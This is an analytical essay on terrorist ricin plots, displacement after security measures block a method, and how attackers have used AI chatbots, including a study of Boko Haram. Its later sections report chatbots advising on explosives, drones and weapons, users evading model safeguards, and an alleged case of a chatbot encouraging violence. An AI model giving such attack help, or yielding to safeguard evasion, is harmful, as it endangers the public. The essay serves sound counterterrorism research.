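Terrorists have never done as much harm with ricin as its reputation suggests they could. An Eastern Bloc intelligence service almost certainly carried out the best-known ricin killing, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978. None of the three best-known jihadist ricin plots since then got as far as using the poison.

The British case was much smaller than it first appeared. In January 2003 police raided a flat in north London, and the authorities announced that they had found traces of ricin. Government scientists soon established that there was no ricin, but the public learned this only when the trial ended in 2005. Kamel Bourgass, the main defendant, had instructions and some of the materials for making poisons. The jury convicted him of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, could not agree on whether he had conspired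 to murder, and acquitted four other men.

Bourgass killed a police officer, Stephen Oake, with a kitchen knife during an arrest in Manchester nine days after the London raid. He was trying to escape, so the stabbing is not evidence of a considered switch from poison to a crude means. We can learn little from the case about any of the four explanations, except that an amateur was interested in poison and had made little progress with it.

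Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State who lived in Cologne, got further. After failing to reach Syria, he began preparing an attack in Germany with his wife, and the court found that they had made some ricin. Police arrested him in June 2018 after a foreign intelligence service noticed suspicious online purchases. In 2020, judges in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife to eight.

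Difficulty making the toxin therefore didn't stop this plot. That counts against a simple version of the constraint explanation, in which beginners fail at the first difficult step. But we can't tell from this whether the couple could have completed the remaining steps, which are a serious obstacle to killing many people with ricin.

The Gujarat case is still before the courts. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency charged three men in May 2026 over an alleged Islamic State plot to poison people in public places with ricin. Police had caught one of them, a Hyderabad doctor named Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, at a toll plaza in November 2025 with illegal weapons in his car, and arrested the other two the same day. According to Deccan Chronicle, investigators allege that the doctor had turned his home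 into a laboratory and that a handler had promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia.

It is unclear how close he was to an attack. Soon after the arrests, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that officials were still testing how lethal his product was and did not know his plan or target. Later accounts are more specific about targets but don't quite agree. IDSA's *Toxic Terrorism* (2026), a commentary from an Indian defence institute, mentions crowded markets and government offices. WaterISAC's *Authorities Disrupt Islamic State Ricin Plot in India*, a notice from a security network for water utilities, lists water supplies, religious sites and public areas.

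In August 2026, a special court refused the doctor bail in the latest reported ruling. As Chavda reported in *અમદાવાદ* (2026), the judge reasoned that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is, and that the home laboratory and unlicensed guns pointed to malicious intent. Indian anti-terrorism law bars bail whenever the accusations appear true on a first look, so the ruling does not establish guilt.

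The prosecutor said that the doctor had three pistols and 30 cartridges with him. Investigators also accuse the group of moving weapons and money for its handlers, so the pistols may have been meant for other people. His case therefore may not be comparable to that of Aum, which had rifles and still wanted nerve agents.

### What an arrest can show

We can learn little from an arrest about whether the method would have worked. If police had stopped Aum's chemists in early 1994, analysts might now cite the sect as further proof that terrorists can't make nerve agents. We also can't assume that the Cologne couple would have killed many people if police had acted later.

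Arrests do depend on the method, though, because searching for an unusual substance can expose a plot. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes an American named Chamberlain who tried to buy ricin and other toxins on an online black market. The authorities arrested him before he had a specific plot. His motive remains unclear, and a judge later criticised the basis for some of the prosecutors' claims. In January 2023, German authorities detained two Iranian brothers over an alleged plot involving ricin and cyanide, after a tip from a foreign intelligence agency (ASIS International, *German Authorities Detain Suspects After Tip on Plot to Deploy Poisonous Chemicals*).

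The longer a plot takes to prepare, the more likely the police are to discover it. If, for example, each month of preparation carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a plot that takes two months has about a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and one that takes eighteen months has about a 60 per cent chance. A plot that ends in arrest may therefore have failed partly because the method was difficult and took longer to prepare.

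This gives other attackers a good reason to avoid such methods, but it doesn't show that they avoid them for that reason. The people in these cases went ahead anyway. Evidence for the reliability explanation would have to come from people who considered poison and dropped it because they feared arrest, and such people are rarely noticed.

### Two cases from 2026

The most serious chemical case reported in 2026 involved a common household poison. On 26 June, police in Mumbai arrested a 39-year-old man who was handing out capsules at a Muharram procession, a Shia mourning ritual, and telling people they were painkillers. Police say he had thousands more with him. Free Press Journal's *Pune Man Who Plotted Mumbai Muharram Procession Tells Police* (2026) reports that at least six people went to hospital, while IDSA counts twelve who fell ill. Neither reports any deaths. According to IDSA, he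 confessed to wanting to kill at least 15,000 people.

IDSA treats this as a potential case of terrorism and warns that attackers may increasingly turn to toxic substances that anyone can buy. The police, however, found no terrorist links and attribute the plan to personal grievances (Dodmani, *No Terror Links Confirmed*, 2026). The charge sheet mentions the accused's repeated defeats in elections to a community body and his anger at what he saw as corruption.

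The capsules were a crude means even though the weapon was chemical, because the poison was easy to get and the method needed no scarce skill. If the police account is right, he reached his victims because he skipped the kind of laboratory work that occupied the ricin plotters. He fell far short of his alleged aim, but officers at the procession noticed him and stepped in, so we can't judge how dangerous the plan was from the small number of victims.

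In the other case, a federal grand jury in Ohio has charged Brandon Baxter with possessing ricin, according to *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges* (Salley, 2026). In 2012, Baxter and others tried to blow up a bridge with explosives that turned out to be fakes from an FBI sting. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) lists two charges, one under the ban on biological weapons and one for possessing a toxin as a legally restricted person. Neither charge, as reported, refers to a planned attack. If prosecutors prove possession and also find that he meant to use the ricin, he would be an example of someone who moved from bombs to poison rather than the reverse.

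### High barriers or unmet demand

Peter Bergen argues from this history that high barriers kept terrorists from using true weapons of mass destruction. His strongest evidence is Islamic State, which produced only a weak chemical weapon despite having resources that few future groups are likely to match. He also points out that terrorists' ricin weapons have almost always been duds.

The evidence for high technical barriers is weaker than one might expect from the number of failures. Among the jihadist cases above, only the chlorine bombs and Islamic State's mustard give direct evidence of how a weapon performed. Soldiers ended al Qaeda's laboratory work, Zawahiri reportedly cancelled the subway plot, and police stopped the Sydney and ricin plots. Policing is also a high barrier, but better technical knowledge might not lower it.

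WaterISAC instead emphasises that people keep trying. It places the Gujarat plot beside a 2015 Islamic State plot to poison water supplies in Kosovo and the case of a Wisconsin woman, charged in 2018, who allegedly urged the group's supporters to poison reservoirs with ricin. It sees a "persisting desire" to cause mass casualties through drinking water. If so, demand for these weapons has continued through more than twenty years of failure, and nobody has yet managed to meet it.

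These examples vary a lot in seriousness, since encouraging strangers online takes much less commitment than setting up a laboratory. Publicity may also explain some of the recurrence, because widely reported ricin arrests remind later plotters of the poison. Interest in poison also looks small compared with interest in other methods. Islamic State carried out hundreds of attacks in 2025, while the publicly known ricin plots by its supporters over the past decade number perhaps a handful. Even if the true number is thirty times higher, most of the group's attackers evidently never tried poison.

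The two readings are compatible. Barriers matter only if some people want to get past them, and recurring attempts show that some do. Both readings therefore support the constraint explanation for the minority who try, though we learn little from them about the majority who never do.

How the minority would use better help is also unclear. Even when made successfully, ricin is a poor weapon for killing crowds. People may choose it because it is famous and sounds easy, and Zawahiri's memo suggests al Qaeda's leaders became interested in such weapons in general for similar reasons. Help with making ricin might therefore lead to more arrests and a few more poisonings, but not the mass deaths that some of these plotters wanted. For that, they would have to switch to a weapon that is much harder to make, and their interest in ricin is only weak evidence that they would.

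## What attackers do when a method is blocked

The brothers in Sydney started work on a poison gas device after their airliner bomb failed, and Aum moved to nerve agents after its bacteria did no harm. Attackers can also lose a method because governments block it, using metal detectors, guards and limits on what shops may sell. How many lives these measures save depends on what the attackers do next.

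Criminologists call it displacement when an offender responds to an obstacle by shifting to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. In the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, crime also falls in places or against targets that nobody protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, gives two reasons for diffusion. Offenders often don't know how far a new measure extends, so they see risk where there is none, and they may decide the crime is no longer worth the effort.

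Blocking a method does little more than delay attacks if all attackers switch to something equally deadly, but even a small obstacle is worthwhile if most of them give up.

### Net lives saved

Suppose a method kills 10 people per attempt on average, counting the attempts that fail. A government blocks it, and 60 per cent of the attackers switch to a method that kills 4. The other 40 per cent give up. The saving per blocked attempt is

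$$K_1 - sK_2 = 10 - 0.6 \times 4 = 7.6 \text{ lives}$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the average deaths from the blocked method and its substitute, and $s$ is the share of attackers who switch. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that widespread switching doesn't by itself make blocking pointless. Even if every attacker switched, the government would still save 6 lives per attempt, because the substitute is less deadly.

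Blocking the method increases deaths if the substitute is deadly enough. If the substitute kills 20 people and 60 per cent of attackers switch to it, each blocked attempt leads to an average of 12 deaths instead of 10. In this case, blocking does harm whenever more than half of the attackers switch.

Blocking a method that rarely works can also do harm, because attackers who would have spent years on it may switch to one that works more often. Suppose a poison plot succeeds one time in fifty and then kills 100 people, for an average of 2 deaths per attempt. If 60 per cent of the plotters turn to guns instead and kill 4 people each, blocking the poison adds an average of 0.4 deaths per attempt. But if the rare success would kill 10,000 people, the average is 200 deaths per attempt, and blocking the poison prevents almost all of them. Whether blocking a sophisticated method saves lives therefore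 depends mostly on how severe and how likely the worst outcomes are, and much less on how many attackers switch.

### How often ordinary offenders switch

Most research on displacement concerns ordinary crime. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder or less tempting. Across the 572 checks for displacement or diffusion (benefits spreading beyond the intended target) in those evaluations, they saw signs of displacement in 26 per cent and diffusion in 27 per cent. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller accounting, crime that moved to nearby places usually cancelled only part of the gain.

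Displacement and diffusion look equally common only because almost half of the checks were about place, where diffusion appeared more often (37 per cent against 23). In the remaining 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Only 49 checks were about a change of method, which matters most for the choice of weapon, and displacement appeared in 11 of them and diffusion in 6. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of focused policing, found diffusion more likely, but it too was about place.

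None of these percentages can be used as $s$ in the formula, because they measure the share of checks in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of offenders who switched. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the results are only a general guide. Some displacement also goes unnoticed, for example when offenders move to another police force's area or take up a crime that victims seldom report.

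Research finds that career criminals are more likely than opportunists to switch methods. People who want money will look for another way to get it, while people who act out of emotion are less likely to switch once their situation changes. A committed terrorist probably resembles the career criminal, and someone who wants to shoot former colleagues in a rage may be closer to the emotional offender. Offenders also tend to stay close to the places, targets and techniques they know.

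If familiarity matters as much for killers as for burglars, attackers whose method is blocked should mostly switch to crude means. A would-be poisoner who meets an obstacle can use a knife or a car instead, but a would-be gunman who can't get a gun is unlikely to learn microbiology.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, there were on average more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide, according to Sandler (2003) in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, William Landes estimated that without screening, and with the chance of arrest unchanged from 1972, there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, mainly in the United States. There were 11 in those years, and Landes notes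 that the authorities caught all the offenders.

Landes counted only hijackings, so he couldn't see whether terrorists had turned to something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for substitutes in quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method, in simplified form, treats the number of attacks of each type in a quarter as

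$$x_t = a + \sum_k B_k x_{t-k} + cD_t + e_t$$

- $x_t$ lists the attacks of each type in quarter $t$, and $a$ their starting levels.
- $B_k$ measures how attacks of every type $k$ quarters earlier affect the present ones.
- $D_t$ is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards.
- $c$ is the immediate effect of the detectors on each type of attack.
- $e_t$ is whatever the model can't explain.

Because each type of attack can influence the others, blocking one can have a different effect in the long run than it does immediately. Enders and Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, hostage sieges, and assassinations.

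Later accounts disagree about how much attackers switched to other methods. Sandler estimated that there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. The new attacks therefore outnumbered the hijackings they replaced. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, cite later figures of just over 12 fewer hijackings and about 4 more hostage incidents, with the increase in hostage incidents eventually reaching just over 5. By those figures, other hostage-taking replaced only about two-fifths of the hijackings.

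A meta-analysis of five airport security studies, summarised on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, found about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more incidents of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from within the same two decades, so their results are far from independent.

The substitutes also seem to have been more dangerous. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. In the later figures that Gaibulloev and Sandler cite, attacks with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and about 12 in the long run. If the detectors caused that rise, this is a historical example of attackers switching to a deadlier method when one was blocked.

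There are good reasons to doubt that airport security caused all of the rise in kidnappings. Most of the people who stopped hijacking planes were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed more than 800 attempts before 1986 and classed only 123 as terrorist. Many of the other hijackers just wanted to get to Cuba. The type of data Enders and Sandler used includes such hijackings if the hijacker had a political purpose, such as asylum. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have got these hijackers to Cuba, so part of the fall in hijackings was probably not offset by other attacks, and part of the rise in kidnappings may have had nothing to do with airports.

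Dugan and colleagues estimated how the 1973 measures changed the rate of new hijacking attempts. Their coefficients imply a fall of about 63 per cent for non-terrorist hijackings and 47 per cent for terrorist ones. Only the non-terrorist fall was statistically significant, and they concluded that the measures had not affected terrorists. That conclusion goes further than their data allow. With so few terrorist cases, a fall of almost half could easily miss significance, and they acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is weak evidence. They also couldn't separate the effect of the detectors from that of other measures introduced in the same two months.

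Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors, to find out whether the same attackers had switched. They found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons. Of these studies, theirs probably has the most suitable design, though its results are the most mixed.

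Blocking hijackings also removed examples for others to copy, a benefit that the formula for net lives saved leaves out. Holden, as described by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful American hijacking for extortion led to two further attempts on average, while failed ones led to none. Dugan and colleagues also found that new attempts became more frequent after several successes close together. If attackers copy what works, as the attention explanation suggests, preventing one success may prevent several later attempts.

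By the late 1970s some hijackers had found weapons or convincing threats that the detectors missed, and hijackings rose again for a few years, reversing some of the gains.

### Deadlier attacks on harder targets

Some attackers persist with a target after its security improves, and they may use more force. Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested for this in attacks on aviation and American diplomatic buildings from 1970 to 2001. University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) reports that extra security did not lead to more attacks with casualties. The researchers counted any attack that hurt or killed at least one person other than the terrorists, so a bombing that killed 200 would count the same as a shooting that wounded one. The result therefore doesn't rule out a rise in the number of people killed per attack.

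A fall in attacks on protected targets doesn't show whether attacks fell overall. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside the secure compounds.

Other evidence suggests that attackers do adapt to strong defences. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which covers attacks from 1970 to 2016, finds that militants use suicide attacks more often against hard targets, and succeed more often when they do. However, it compares different targets rather than the same target before and after it was fortified. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* reports that as airport security grew stricter, al Qaeda began to count an attack as a success even if the bomb failed to go off, because getting that far demonstrated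 its abilities. Stricter security makes a target more attractive to an attacker who thinks this way.

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a much larger test. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined attacks on American targets from 1994 to 2013 and found that they fell both at home and overseas. If tighter security at home had pushed terrorists abroad, the overseas attacks should have risen. They point out that most groups hostile to the United States were busy with local conflicts and had rarely attacked far from home, so there were few such attacks to displace. Gaibulloev and Sandler nevertheless cite studies in which attacks of all kinds shifted from North America and Europe towards the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Both findings could be right, because a group that gives up on reaching America may attack people other than Americans.

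In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same team found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 per cent to about 64 per cent. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was only 18 percentage points. The share for other countries' targets did not change significantly. The team blames American counterterrorism for creating a more lethal threat.

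The share of attacks that are deadly can rise even if the number of deadly attacks doesn't. Suppose 23 out of 100 attacks kill someone, and new security measures then prevent 64 of the other 77. The deadly share rises to 23 out of 36, or 64 per cent. The real change was probably a mixture of fewer non-deadly attacks and more deadly ones, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also gave militants many more chances to kill Americans. Judging whether security saved lives would require the number of deaths as well as the share of attacks that caused them.

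### When household gas became harmless

Suicide in Britain is an unusually clear case of a method disappearing. In the early 1960s the most common means was household gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide. The gas industry changed how it made gas and later switched to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. Suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while the share involving gas fell from more than 40 per cent to almost zero.

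Gas suicides made up more than 40 per cent of the 5,714 deaths, or roughly 2,300, and the total fell by about 2,000. Even if every extra suicide by other methods was due to displacement, only a few hundred people a year, on balance, can have switched methods and died. Ronald Clarke, who later helped to draw up the MURDEROUS list, and Pat Mayhew explored what this meant for crime in *The British gas suicide story and its criminological implications* (1988). If people in such despair often don't look for another method, it is hard to argue that blocked criminals always do.

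Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that gas suicides fell among men and women of all ages as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell, and this timing supports a causal link. Suicides by other methods generally rose, possibly because some people switched methods. However, Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by other methods had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment between 1955 and 1980. Unemployment was rising in the 1960s, so some of the increase might have happened even without the change in gas.

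The effect looked smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that a coincidental rise in deaths by other methods hid the benefit there. They may be right, but their argument depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the change. A researcher who attributed the same rise to displacement would conclude that the change prevented fewer deaths.

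The comparison with mass killing has limits. Many suicidal crises are short, so a person who couldn't use the gas in the kitchen at the worst moment might survive until it passed. Someone who plans an attack for months has time to find another way. Attackers may also have comrades who encourage them, and many want an audience. The gas case is probably most relevant to impulsive attackers who depend on whatever weapon is at hand, and has little relevance to a group like Aum.

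### Controls on bomb ingredients

Rules on explosives precursors, the chemicals used in home-made bombs, are meant to block a weapon instead of protecting a target. Many of these chemicals have ordinary household or farm uses, so governments can't simply ban them. The European Union has restricted their sale to the public since 2014 and tightened its rules in 2021. Private buyers can't get the more dangerous products without a licence, and some countries don't issue licences at all. Sellers must report suspicious purchases, large losses and thefts within 24 hours. The rules are meant to make bombs harder to build and to expose people who try.

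The European Commission reported in 2017 that fewer of these products were on the market and that businesses were alerting the authorities more often. This suggests that the rules changed what shops did, but it doesn't show how many bombings they prevented. Attackers in Paris, Brussels and Manchester still used home-made explosives between 2015 and 2017, after the first rules took effect, and nobody can count the people who gave up when they couldn't buy what they needed.

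The rules would be hard to evaluate well because they applied across the whole EU, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and because bombings are rare enough that a few plots can change the trend. More reports of suspicious purchases could mean that more people are trying to make bombs or that shops are paying more attention. Evaluations of counterterrorism are generally weak. For *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that contained at least moderately rigorous evaluations. Cronin's favourable view of dynamite regulation is more encouraging, but it is a historian's judgement about a period when much else was changing.

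Displacement is just as hard to measure here. Precursor rules may have helped make knives prominent in Western European attacks, but strict gun laws or imitation of earlier stabbings may also have contributed. Even if every would-be bomber used a knife or a car instead, the rules would still save lives if those attacks killed fewer people on average than attempted bombings do. It is not certain that they would, because many home-made bombs, like Jabbar's in New Orleans, kill nobody.

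## What attackers have used AI for so far

By 2025, some people planning attacks were asking chatbots for advice. The best-known count of such cases is in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, a July 2026 press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. The group counted over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, other violent extremists or mass attackers used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

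The release gives these totals without listing the cases, so outsiders can't tell how much AI mattered in each. The group's director, Adam Hadley, describes them as cases in "a real plot or attack", which suggests that the totals include plots the police stopped, according to WaterISAC's *Understanding Terrorists Increasing Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few attacks may account for most of the deaths. If the tracker includes the New Orleans truck attack, that attack alone accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths.

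Thirty cases is few compared with the 2,944 terrorist attacks that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted in 2025 alone, or even the 45 that Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) recorded in the European Union that year. But security agencies often don't reveal how an attacker used AI, as DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out, and in many cases nobody may have checked. Probably far more than 30 attackers have used AI, though it may have made a real difference in fewer than 30 attacks.

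### Bombs, vehicles, knives and guns

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Nobody else died. According to *Incident 886* in the AI Incident Database, he reportedly used ChatGPT to look for publicly available information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks regulations. He could probably have found much of this with an ordinary search engine, though more slowly.

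Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. The FBI said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with shipping him bomb ingredients, a kind of help a chatbot can't give.

In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks. According to *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. His claim doesn't show whether the AI told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

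The New Orleans attack appears in some accounts of AI-enabled terrorism because Jabbar wore smart glasses. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that MEMRI, an institute that monitors extremist media, listed the attack among three high-profile incidents. But he is known to have used the glasses to film the street, which any small camera could have done, so this counts as AI assistance only in a very loose sense.

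A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 used AI more extensively. Wells says the attacker used it to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, and SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites court records showing that he researched the stabbing with ChatGPT. Advice can't help much with a stabbing, though, because stabbings have so few difficult steps.

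AI's role is less clear in a February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia. DW reports that the province plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the 18-year-old attacker's violent ChatGPT activity. Violent conversations may be a warning sign without having helped the attacker.

Chatbots may also have encouraged people to attack. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* recounts that he had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes a more extreme but unproven allegation, from a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who went armed to a storage facility near Miami airport in September 2025. The lawsuit claims that Google's Gemini had convinced him that a truck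 was bringing the chatbot a robot body and had told him to stage a catastrophic accident. No truck came, and he killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

If chatbots do encourage people in this way, they could lead more people to attempt attacks without teaching anyone a new skill, and those attackers might still choose crude weapons, as Chail did with his crossbow.

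### What former Boko Haram members described

Individual cases are little guide to what an organised group might do with AI over several years. The best evidence on that comes from a study of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement, which Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. The conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State.

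HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, and ADF Magazine says they were last involved in 2024. She told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that people opened up only after a lot of trust-building. Interviewees reached this way are unlikely to be representative of the group, but a random sample of jihadist commanders isn't realistic.

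News outlets disagree about when Juelich interviewed them. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says 2025 and 2026. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* says "over the past year", which would mean mid-2025 onwards, while France 24 puts the latest interviews in mid-2025. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich says her interviews "cover" 2023 to about the middle of 2025. That probably explains most of the confusion, since the earlier dates seem to be when members used AI, and most of the interviews probably took place later.

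Both factions used AI before, during and after operations. They consulted at least six models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Boko Haram gets much of its equipment by raiding military bases. In the past, a commander who captured an unfamiliar weapon had to wait for advice from contacts or a visit from a trainer. Members told Juelich that they now asked a chatbot how to maintain the weapon and fix faults.

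Commanders also asked about tactics. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men on an attack in which 60 died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. ISWAP fighters couldn't get past the trenches around army bases. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, so they asked AI how to do it. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member said that after practice they could jump the trenches in their next attack. But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

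Former members said AI had also helped them make more powerful explosives. Some members died in experiments after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich couldn't tell whether the instructions were wrong or the members had followed them badly. One interviewee told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," which is hard to reconcile with the reported deaths.

The drone programme is the best candidate for a capability that was new to ISWAP, although armed drones were already used in warfare. The group had tried for a long time to turn drones into weapons, with help from the internet and foreign contacts. Interviewees said that AI gave them the specific answers they needed to succeed.

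Each faction had AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International. Operatives linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and trained selected commanders. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Low-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions to superiors. The models refused some requests, but interviewees said that trained users could often evade the safeguards.

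### How far the testimony can be trusted

Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, describes the evidence as "field testimony, not server logs". Interviewees recalled events from perhaps one to three years earlier. Some may have exaggerated to impress a researcher, and others may have credited AI with a success that owed more to practice or foreign trainers.

Members of two rival factions, with different outside contacts, gave similar accounts, so it's unlikely that the whole story is invented. The study is therefore good evidence that both factions used AI for military purposes, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained from it. Google told the New York Times that its specialists had examined the study and judged the chatbot's answers too general to be misused. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a commander's satisfaction with an answer doesn't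 show that the answer was good.

How much uplift AI provided depends on what the group could have done without it, which differed between uses. For captured weapons, the alternative was to wait for an expert, so AI mainly saved time. For drones, the group was already getting advice from several sources, and it is hard to say whether AI supplied information the group couldn't have got elsewhere or just the last piece it needed.

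HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. A passage from the study quoted by ASIS International goes somewhat further, saying that several improvements together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on multiple sites, that no single improvement could have enabled. Even if that's right, the group may not have needed AI for each improvement.

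Attack statistics can't show whether AI has made a group more powerful either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they killed 384 people. Most of the AI use that Juelich's interviewees described took place in 2024 or earlier, before the rise. AI might have had a delayed effect, or the group might have benefited from foreign trainers, captured equipment or a weaker opponent. Juelich says there are too many confounding variables to attribute a group's greater power to AI.

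A better test would compare ISWAP with a similar group that didn't use AI, to see whether ISWAP's attacks grew faster after the training began, but no close match exists. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, told the same podcast that al-Shabaab in Somalia seems to be behind Boko Haram in using AI. But al-Shabaab also faces an unprecedented American air campaign, and the Somali government uses AI cameras to track vehicles in Mogadishu. If al-Shabaab's attacks grew more slowly than ISWAP's, any of these differences could be the reason.

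### Slow adoption or underestimated adoption

Before Juelich's study, many researchers thought that terrorists had been slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for propaganda. In September 2025, Wells, a security consultant and former UN counterterrorism official, described their adoption as "largely ad hoc and experimental". He contrasted them with organised criminals, who had quickly used AI for fraud and cybercrime. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so he doubted that a lack of skill or money explained the difference. He suggested that terrorists may simply find their existing methods good enough.

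Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reach a similar conclusion in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They accept that terrorists are increasingly using AI, but find that it has made planning and research more efficient without providing new capabilities. They also cite an unpublished 2026 paper in which the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observes that jihadists don't appear to be using generative AI and attributes this to a lack of operational need.

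Juelich's interviews are hard to reconcile with Hegghammer's observation, at least for Boko Haram. She argues that researchers underestimated how much jihadists had adopted AI because they studied what jihadists posted online, where propaganda is easy to find but a conversation with a chatbot about a captured weapon leaves no public trace. Groups also have reasons to hide their use of AI. Her explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that other groups have adopted AI as thoroughly as Boko Haram. Her report does argue that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too.

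The two sides disagree much less about what AI does for attackers. Juelich says she mostly sees "compounding efficiency gains". Bacon puts the improvement at 5 to 10 per cent in some activities and some organisations, perhaps 20 at most, though nobody has measured this. In 2025 Hadley said terrorists were using AI to speed up existing activities rather than to revolutionise their capabilities (ADF Magazine (2026)). He has since sounded more worried, telling DW that a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from a manual.

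Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden, goes further, saying AI lets groups do "trial and error without necessarily having to try" (Leiden University (2026)). That may be true of choosing between battle plans, but the deaths in motorcycle training suggest it is less true of physical skills.

Juelich thinks that gradual improvement may eventually let a group solve a problem it had never been able to solve, and she gives ISWAP's drones as an example. If so, the next gain could be large even after a long run of modest ones.

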